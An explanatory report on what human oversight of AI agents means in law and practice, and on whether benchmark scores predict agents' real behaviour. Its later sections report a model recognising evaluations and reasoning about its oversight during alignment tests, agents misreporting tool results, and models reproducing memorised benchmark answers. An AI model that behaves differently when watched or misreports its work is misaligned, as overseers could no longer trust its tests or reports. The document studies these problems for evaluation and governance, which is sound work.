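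Supervision is a poor test of whether a human is in the loop when the agent's action is over before the supervisor can respond. If the payment system settles a refund in two seconds, a supervisor with a stop button counts as in the loop even though she can only prevent the next refund. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The observer that Feng and colleagues describe is an extreme case, since she can shut down all of the agent's activity but can't correct an individual refund.

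For a third group, the human in the loop is the person who sets the agent's limits and answers for the results. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* has a separate level for agents that act alone within set limits on their authority, such as a spending cap. The case for counting the person who set the cap is that she had time to think, consult a lawyer and look at test results, which a clerk can't do while a customer waits. Making her answerable also stops the airline from blaming a junior clerk for a system that senior people designed.

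But almost every deployment meets this definition, because somebody always chose the settings. Suppose the manager caps refunds at 300 euros, accepts responsibility in writing and goes on leave for three months. She would still count as the human in the loop even if the agent misread the new policy while she was away and no one checked the refunds.

Mitchell and colleagues hold the most demanding view, that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if she "can independently see into the loop". In practice, a person counts if she can notice an error and change the outcome. Her view has to be independent because agents sometimes misreport what their tools returned. A clerk who reads the agent's summary of a booking depends on the system she is supposed to check. She avoids this if her screen takes the fare directly from the booking database. The argument for this view is that people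 want oversight to catch mistakes, and the other definitions describe a person's position in the process but not whether she can catch mistakes from there.

This definition is also the hardest to apply. An approval rule is visible in a system's design, but finding out whether overseers notice errors requires observing them, and the answer may change with the workload. The definition also includes people whom nobody would call overseers. A customer who receives 140 euros instead of 240 will probably notice, complain and get the rest. She detected the error and changed the outcome, but she isn't responsible for the agent, and a customer who receives too much may keep quiet. The definition should therefore also require that the person has a duty to look for errors in both directions.

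### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense's influential *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each act. The directive applies only to weapons and doesn't cover cyber capabilities, but its approach resembles the view that a person should set limits and answer for the results.

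The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, like a guided missile that steers itself to a chosen target. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Writers often call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

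The directive permits all three. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that target equipment rather than people to defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

Human judgment can therefore come well before any shot, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. The US government wrote in a 2018 white paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. The Department of Defense requires the weapon to complete an engagement within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for more input.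 It also requires controls that show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs. An airline could similarly let its AI agent refund tickets only for flights cancelled this week, and require it to stop and ask about anything else.

Critics object that the key phrase remains undefined. The Arms Control Association complains that the 2023 revision again fails to clarify it, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been central to the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant. Flexible wording has an advantage, since a rule strict enough for an attack on a building could make missile defence impossible. But the phrase alone is not enough to establish that a particular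 weapon falls short. In practice, most of the constraint comes from the limits on time and area, the testing and the senior review.

The terms are still changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. It describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", and future systems as ones in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official was talking about current practice and the AI-initiated actions are a future possibility.

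Even so, the doctrine's wording is unusual. If a human must initiate the action, a clerk who approves a refund the agent proposed isn't in the loop. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees a similar lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story, adds that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapons autonomy, so the 2023 text may change.

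### One refund agent, four verdicts

Suppose the airline lets its agent pay refunds of up to 300 euros by itself. Larger refunds go to a clerk, who sees the customer's name, the booking number and the amount, and must press a button to release the money. A supervisor watches a live list of payments and can halt the agent. A manager set the limits and answers to the board for any losses. In the week of the misread policy, the agent pays 300 mistaken refunds of 240 euros each. It also proposes the 420-euro refund on a 240-euro fare, and the clerk approves it.

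| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | Fails | Nobody approved the 300 smaller refunds |
| A person supervises and can interrupt | Passes | The supervisor watches the payments and can halt the agent |
| A person sets the limits and answers for the results | Passes | The manager did both |
| A person is able to notice an error and change the outcome | Fails | The clerk could refuse the 420 euros but couldn't see the fare, and the supervisor's list shows neither fares nor policy |

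The airline could change the first "fails" to a pass by declaring that refunds of 300 euros or less aren't consequential. That is defensible for one 240-euro refund, but much less defensible for 300 such refunds.

A small change to the clerk's screen, showing the fare from the booking database beside the amount, would matter more. She could then see that 420 doesn't match 240 and refuse the payment, so the airline would have a person who can notice that error and change the outcome. The other three verdicts would stay the same. She still couldn't catch the policy error, because the smaller refunds never reach her.

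The airline could take the clerk out of the process and hold every refund for an hour, which would give someone a chance to catch both errors. The supervisor's list would show the fare and the policy clause that the agent relied on, and she could cancel any payment during that hour. This fails the approval test, since a refund goes out if she does nothing. It passes the other three as long as she can keep up. With 3,000 refunds a week spread evenly over day and night, whoever is on shift would have a little over three minutes for each.

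The airline could instead send all 3,000 refunds to clerks who see only a name and an amount. This would pass the test of whether a human approves each refund, and an auditor who applied only that test would prefer it to the one-hour hold. But the clerks would have no way to notice the wrong fare or the misread policy.

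## What the law counts as human involvement

Legislators and regulators have set two kinds of test for human involvement, which apply however a company describes its arrangements. Data protection law gives people rights when a company makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build and staff certain systems so that a person can oversee them, but it rarely requires anyone to review a particular decision.

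Most of these rules don't clearly cover the refund agent, but they do cover the airline's other agent, which screens job applicants. Suppose this agent scores each application and recommends inviting or rejecting the applicant, and a recruiter then confirms or changes the recommendation.

### Rights against decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises it. In each case, the company must protect the person's interests, for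 example by letting them ask for a human to intervene.

Regulators don't accept that a recruiter's click is enough to stop a rejection from being "solely" automated. If it were, any company could easily avoid Article 22. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under this guidance, reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. Their involvement can't be "just a token gesture".

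Formal authority to override a system may not be enough if reviewers are afraid to use it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. If they routinely agree with it and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

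The Court of Justice of the EU took this reasoning further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted the agency to explain the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to explain it.

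After SCHUFA, Article 22 can apply to the earlier steps of a process even if a person makes the final decision. If the airline buys scores from an outside firm and its recruiter nearly always follows them, the firm may be making automated decisions about the applicants. But the Court didn't set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so it is unclear how the judgment applies to a recruiter who follows the score 80% of the time. The case also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so if the airline runs the agent itself, the guidance on token involvement is a more direct basis for a complaint.

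### Systems that a person is able to oversee

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
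- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools and methods are available;
- (d) decide in any situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

For the screening agent, the provider might document that the scores are less reliable for people who trained abroad (a), warn recruiters about relying too much on the scores (b), show which parts of the application lowered a score (c), put an override button beside each recommendation (d) and add a switch that suspends screening (e). The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer (the airline) to carry out. Article 26 requires the airline to assign oversight to people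 with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires the recruiter to read every application. Article 14 requires a human check before each action only for remote biometric identification, not for recruitment. The deployer may not act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. EU or national law can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

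*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises how the Act divides responsibility. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness is hard to enforce, and focusing on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider may display a clear warning about over-reliance while the airline gives its recruiter a daily quota that leaves no time to act on it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it for each decision.

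The airline doesn't have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU who objects to an automated rejection must rely mainly on the GDPR.

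### The UK's test

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The UK GDPR, the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". It also lets a minister specify by regulation which cases do or don't meet that test.

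Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator as saying that the UK's rules on automated decisions have moved from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". For most personal data, a UK employer may let software reject job applicants by itself, but the employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply when the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records.

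The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the fullest account of meaningful involvement. Under the draft, a person should review the decision when the review can affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

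The timing rules exclude several arrangements that companies might call a human in the loop. The involvement must come before the company applies the decision, so a manager who reviews rejections only when applicants complain doesn't count. Someone who only designed the system doesn't count either, because they acted long before anyone applied. Checking a random sample isn't enough, because applicants outside the sample get no human review. The ICO advises companies to record how the person was involved in each decision.

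The ICO applied these ideas to recruitment in a separate report, based on voluntary contact with more than 30 employers. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making them. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training requires her to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

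Under this approach, the same manager can be meaningfully involved in one applicant's case and not in the next. Her actions in each case matter more than her training or job description. The sample of employers was small and voluntary, so it can't show how common the problem is across the UK. The case study is still a useful guide to how the regulator would classify similar conduct.

This guidance may change. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

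### California's definition and Singapore's checkpoints

California regulates technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

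During the rulemaking, critics argued that companies could satisfy this definition with very little review. Some said businesses in New York City had used minimal human involvement to avoid a law on hiring software. One proposal would have required reviewers to have sufficient "authority, resources, and time". Businesses instead wanted the rule to depend on whether a reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, with no duty to review each result.

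The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected both requests in its *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to public comments. It replied that analysing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources", and that a reviewer doesn't have to analyse "all" information. These replies show how the agency understands its rule, but without an explicit time requirement, companies have more room to argue about what was necessary.

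The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations* took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with its rules on automated decisions, according to the National Law Review.

In Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends that they regularly audit whether the oversight remains effective. Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* adds that organisations should consider what form an approval request takes and give the approver its context.

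MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance, so a company doesn't break a law merely by ignoring it. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with case studies and more on automation bias, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

| Rules | Who must be involved | When | With what knowledge | With what power |
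|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with regulators' guidance | A reviewer who takes an active part | While the decision is still open | Enough competence to weigh up and interpret the recommendation | Authority to go against it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the deployer assigns, and at least two for remote biometric identification | While the system is in use | Its capacities and limits, automation bias, and how to interpret the output | To override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
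| UK GDPR, with draft guidance | Someone who reviews every decision | Before the company applies it | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks, and the relevant data on the person | Discretion and authority to alter it |
| California | A human reviewer | When the business makes the decision | How to interpret the output, and other relevant information | Authority to make or change the decision |
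| Singapore (voluntary) | A human approver | At set checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions | The context of the request | To approve the action or not |

A company that fails one of these tests hasn't necessarily broken the law. In the EU, an airline whose recruiter was involved only in name would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. The ICO lets UK employers either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or automate the decisions with the required safeguards. In California, the airline would have to carry out a risk assessment and give applicants advance notice, access to information and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. According to another National Law Review article, if a reviewer doesn't meet the definition, the business must describe her actual role, for instance by stating that she lacked the authority to overrule the system.

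### Agents that fall outside the rules

An agent can do serious damage without making a decision about anybody, for example by deleting a company's source code or ordering a million unwanted screws. Article 22 and the UK and California rules therefore don't apply to such an agent. The AI Act's oversight duties apply only if the agent's use is high-risk, for example because it is a safety component of a power grid. Singapore's framework covers these agents, and its emphasis on irreversible actions suits them, but it is voluntary.

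The refund agent is harder to classify. A refund isn't among California's significant decisions, which PYMNTS lists as those about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Under the UK and EU rules, refusing a refund might count as significant if the passenger is legally entitled to the money or badly needs it. The ICO notes that similar decisions can affect some people significantly and others hardly at all. It advises companies that can't confidently tell the two groups apart to apply the safeguards to everyone.

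The same draft excludes software that only applies a rule a human has already set, such as a list of accepted payment cards. A program that refunds every ticket for a cancelled flight might be excluded, but an agent that reads a passenger's explanation and judges whether the policy covers her probably wouldn't be.

Even if these rules applied to refunds, they would not protect the airline from its agent's mistakes, because data protection law gives rights to the person affected by a decision. The 300 customers who receive mistaken refunds under the misread policy have no reason to contest them. The airline has to decide for itself how much human checking that risk justifies.

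Businesses asked California to exempt agents that do routine tasks from its rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency declined, because coverage depends on whether the business uses the tool to make a significant decision about a consumer. An agent that schedules interviews would normally fall outside the rules, but it would be covered if the business let it reject applicants.

It can also be hard to identify the decision when an agent takes many steps. Suppose the screening agent notices that an applicant's safety certificate is missing, chooses not to ask her for it, and then gives her a low score for not having one. The recruiter sees a reasonable score and confirms it. The choice not to ask might count as a decision under the ICO's broad definition, because it is a conclusion that influences later action. But the examples in the draft mostly concern single outcomes, such as a lease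 or a credit limit, and don't show how far back in a run a reviewer has to look.

### 400 decisions in a day

Suppose the recruiter confirms 400 of the screening agent's recommendations in an eight-hour day and changes none. If she takes no breaks, she has an average of 72 seconds for each applicant. She can open the full application and has the authority to change any recommendation.

A regulator applying Article 22 would want to know whether she weighed up each recommendation or routinely accepted it. Her agreement in 400 cases out of 400 is a warning sign but not proof, since the agent may have been right every time. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of 400 correct recommendations in a row is 0.99^400, or about 2%. Unless the agent is much more accurate than that, she has very probably confirmed at least one error. A court following SCHUFA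 would also consider how strongly the outcomes depended on the agent's score. Article 22 sets neither a maximum rate of agreement nor a minimum time per case.

The UK draft gives the clearest basis for a finding against the airline, because it requires meaningful involvement in every decision. The recruiter averaged 72 seconds per applicant, but her time on each could have varied widely. If she spent 30 seconds on each of 340 low-scoring applicants, she would have had just over five minutes for each of the other 60. The ICO could accept her involvement in those 60 decisions as meaningful and still treat the 340 as solely automated, much like the red candidates in its case study.

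Spending exactly 72 seconds on each applicant might not help. At 250 words a minute, the reviewer could read 300 words about each one. That could be plenty if the agent checked only whether applicants held a pilot's licence, but if it based its recommendation on 1,000 words of answers, she could hardly have taken the relevant material into account. The draft doesn't specify how much of the original material a reviewer must read, or whether she may rely on the agent's summary.

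In California, the case would depend on whether the reviewer analysed the output and the other relevant information. The California Privacy Protection Agency could argue that 72 seconds was too short for that. The airline could reply that she doesn't have to analyse all the information and that her experience lets her work quickly. The rule contains no number that would settle the dispute. More generally, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a person isn't in the loop if she lacks the time, background or skill to judge what she approves.

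Once the AI Act's duties apply, an authority would check whether the provider had designed the recruiter's screen so that she could understand, question and override a score, and whether the airline had given her training, authority and support. The airline could point to a working override button and a completed training course. The authority might answer that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that pace. Article 14 doesn't settle whether someone is "enabled" to override a recommendation if she has an override button but no time to find out whether she should use it.

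An auditor following Singapore's framework would first check whether the airline had made rejection a checkpoint that needs approval, and whether each request gave the recruiter enough context. The framework also recommends auditing human oversight, which is the most direct way to investigate a day with 400 confirmations and no changes. It wouldn't make the airline liable for what the auditor found.

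The airline can avoid most of these arguments by giving reviewers more time. Ten minutes for each of 400 applicants comes to about 67 hours, or more than eight working days of recruiter time instead of one. In the UK, it could instead accept that the decisions are automated, inform the applicants, and have people reconsider the cases of those who object. If 20 applicants object and each case takes half an hour, the reviews would take only 10 hours, but the other 380 applicants would have no human review.

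## Do test scores predict how agents behave in use?

Suppose two refund agents score 80% and 60% on a customer-service benchmark, and an airline buys the higher-scoring one. The airline is making three inferences that Kirgis and colleagues distinguish: that the score reflects what the agent is capable of, that this capability will be useful to the airline, and that a capable agent will also behave safely with passengers' money. Each can be wrong even if the others are right. For instance, a good agent can score badly because the answer key is full of mistakes, and an agent that resolves most requests correctly may still give refunds to passengers who aren't entitled to them if they argue long enough.

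### From score to capability

Kirgis and colleagues tested how well scores reflect capability on the airline tasks of τ-bench. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a simple scaffold from the benchmark's developer. They looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these suspicious cases to help write a rubric. Language models applied the rubric to the logs, and the team then checked every task by hand.

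They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous customer instructions, and eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grading. For example, when upgrading a cabin, one tool changed the price but not the cabin.

Over all 50 tasks, the models' average pass^5 (the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five attempts) was 20.8%. Over the 25 sound tasks it was 40.0%. Because the two halves are the same size, the average x on the flawed tasks follows from

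(40.0 + x) / 2 = 20.8,

so x = 1.6%. The flawed tasks were close to automatic failures, and an agent that solved every sound task every time would have scored only a little over 50%.

The search for flawed tasks started from ones that agents failed, which biases the comparison. Removing the 25 lowest-scoring tasks from any benchmark raises the average, even if nothing is wrong with them. Here it would have raised the average to 41.6%, nearly the same as removing the flawed tasks did. The doubling is therefore not evidence that the tasks were flawed, but anyone can check the tasks directly, for example by comparing a date of birth in the answer key with the one in the database.

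Amazon's separate audit flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. If both teams had chosen at random, the overlap would have been about 12. Removing only those 20 shared tasks would put the average pass^5 between 33% and 35%. This estimate is more cautious than 40.0%, but it still means the published benchmark understated what these agents could do by more than a third.

A search that starts from failures also misses flaws that raise scores. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that immediately ends every conversation passes 38% of the airline tasks. It passes because the correct outcome in those tasks leaves the database unchanged, and the grader doesn't require the agent to tell the customer anything. The 13 models averaged below 38% on pass^5. If many of the tasks that this agent passes remain among the 25 sound ones, the corrected score of 40.0% still includes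 some credit for doing nothing.

### The SWE-bench audits

Coding benchmarks have had similar problems on a larger scale. SWE-bench gives agents bug reports from open-source Python projects and grades their fixes with the projects' own tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the industry's standard measure of coding agents.

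OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task never specified, such as the name of a new function. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the task. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full set, so an agent that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

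But models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one its reasoning mentioned a parameter that appears in the project's release notes but not in the task. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all of them reproduced parts of some fixes or problem descriptions. Because strict tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, two agents that both score 80% may differ considerably in skill.

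OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken, and a review by five engineers per task put the number at 249, about a third of the benchmark. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The other 445 tasks did not get the same review, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher.

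OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust, because benchmarks rank its own models. But the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the older benchmark flawed in *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where it publishes its own results.

### A score belongs to a model and its harness

A benchmark tests the scaffold along with the model, so even a sound score can change when the model doesn't. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. If one company tests its model with a carefully tuned scaffold and another uses a simple one, a gap of that size may not reflect any difference between the models.

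Less visible changes also affect scores. On a cybersecurity test that Kirgis and colleagues also cite, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages. Epoch AI says it significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so the scaffold may account for part of any improvement between scores from before and after that date.

In a customer-service test, the simulated customer is also part of the harness. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure comes from three runs and varied by about three points between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. *UserProxyBench* (2026) proposes grading the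 simulated user separately from the agent, because the simulated user controls when the agent receives information.

### From capability to usefulness

A passing grade doesn't guarantee work that companies can use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) written by AI agents. The agents were based on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

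To measure how strict the reviewers were, METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than those from the automated grader, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Reasons for rejection included poor style, broken code elsewhere in the project, and failure to fix the reported bug.

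The study may exaggerate the gap. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have made the human baseline too high. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and better instructions might solve many of the style problems. The most recent model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. The result is still strong evidence against assuming that an agent with a score of 60% will resolve 60% of a project's bugs. It is much weaker evidence against using scores to rank agents, because an agent with a higher score may also have more of its work accepted.

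Customer service tests have a similar problem, because language models play the customers in most of them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once and quietly changed their approach when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this "easy mode" inflates success rates.

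The effect on success rates may be modest for the better simulators. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate between groups of users. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average difference from real people was about 10 percentage points, but separate batches of human participants also differed from each other by about 8 points.

The findings on quality are more troubling for a company that wants satisfied customers, because the benchmark's pass-or-fail grade was largely unrelated to participants' ratings. After each conversation, participants rated such things as how efficient it was and whether they would use the agent again. An agent could pass by leaving the database in the right state, even if it had asked a passenger for her booking number four times.

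Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people to work with a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with American participants 39.0% of the time. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with these participants 30.8% of the time. Some of that second difference probably arose because the team chose those tasks for their repeated failures, and a few successes would be likely in any new set of runs. The shortfall on the 60% tasks is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

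The overall success rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. An airline that tested its agent only on simulated customers could easily miss this difference.

Both experiments gave participants a script and invented orders, so they only partly resemble real use. According to *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built with companies that deploy agents, business goals include constraints that outsiders can't see, experts judge the work by several criteria, and the requirements keep changing.

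### From capability to safe conduct

Agents with the same score can fail for different reasons, and some failures are much more serious than others. In 13 of the 25 sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find the conversations in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

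An airline choosing by score would have rated the two equally. The ratio is uncertain because there were only 13 tasks and a model did the labelling. It probably also depends on how insistent the simulated customers were. Real passengers who find that an agent gives in may tell others, which would make the difference more expensive than in the test.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure such differences more systematically. They use twelve metrics for four properties:

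- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at a similar cost;
- robustness, or whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates right answers from wrong ones;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

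They designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. For example, the consistency of outcomes on a task with success rate p is

(2p − 1)².

This consistency score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds 80% of the time. A consistent agent isn't necessarily a good one, but the airline can plan around an agent that always fails at the same tasks.

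Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks that Amazon's audit had judged sound. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

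The headline trend depends partly on how the metrics were combined. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling tool faults and changed formats, so those scores had little room to improve. Agents also lose points in the overall score for reaching the right result by a different route each time, which may matter to an auditor but not to a passenger. The overall score leaves out safety, where the results were more encouraging because the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model. All of these results come from one scaffold per benchmark, and a language model judged the violations.

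A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. These labels don't show that the model acts on the difference. But in tests of alignment, which look for deception or cheating, the model considered how it was being overseen in its written reasoning for 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of such tests. The refund agent's good conduct therefore deserves less weight in an obviously artificial test than in a realistic one.

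### Would better tasks be enough?

Defenders of benchmarks reply that most of these faults belong to particular tests, and that better tasks would remove them. They are largely right about the link between score and capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were significantly more accurate on the sound airline tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also looked better calibrated on the sound tasks, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

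The history of SWE-bench suggests that such repairs are slow and incomplete, since SWE-bench Verified was already a repaired version of the benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues add that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Even correct unit tests would not show whether a maintainer wants the code, and judging that requires human graders. OpenAI points to GDPval, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the solutions, but admits that this takes a lot of resources.

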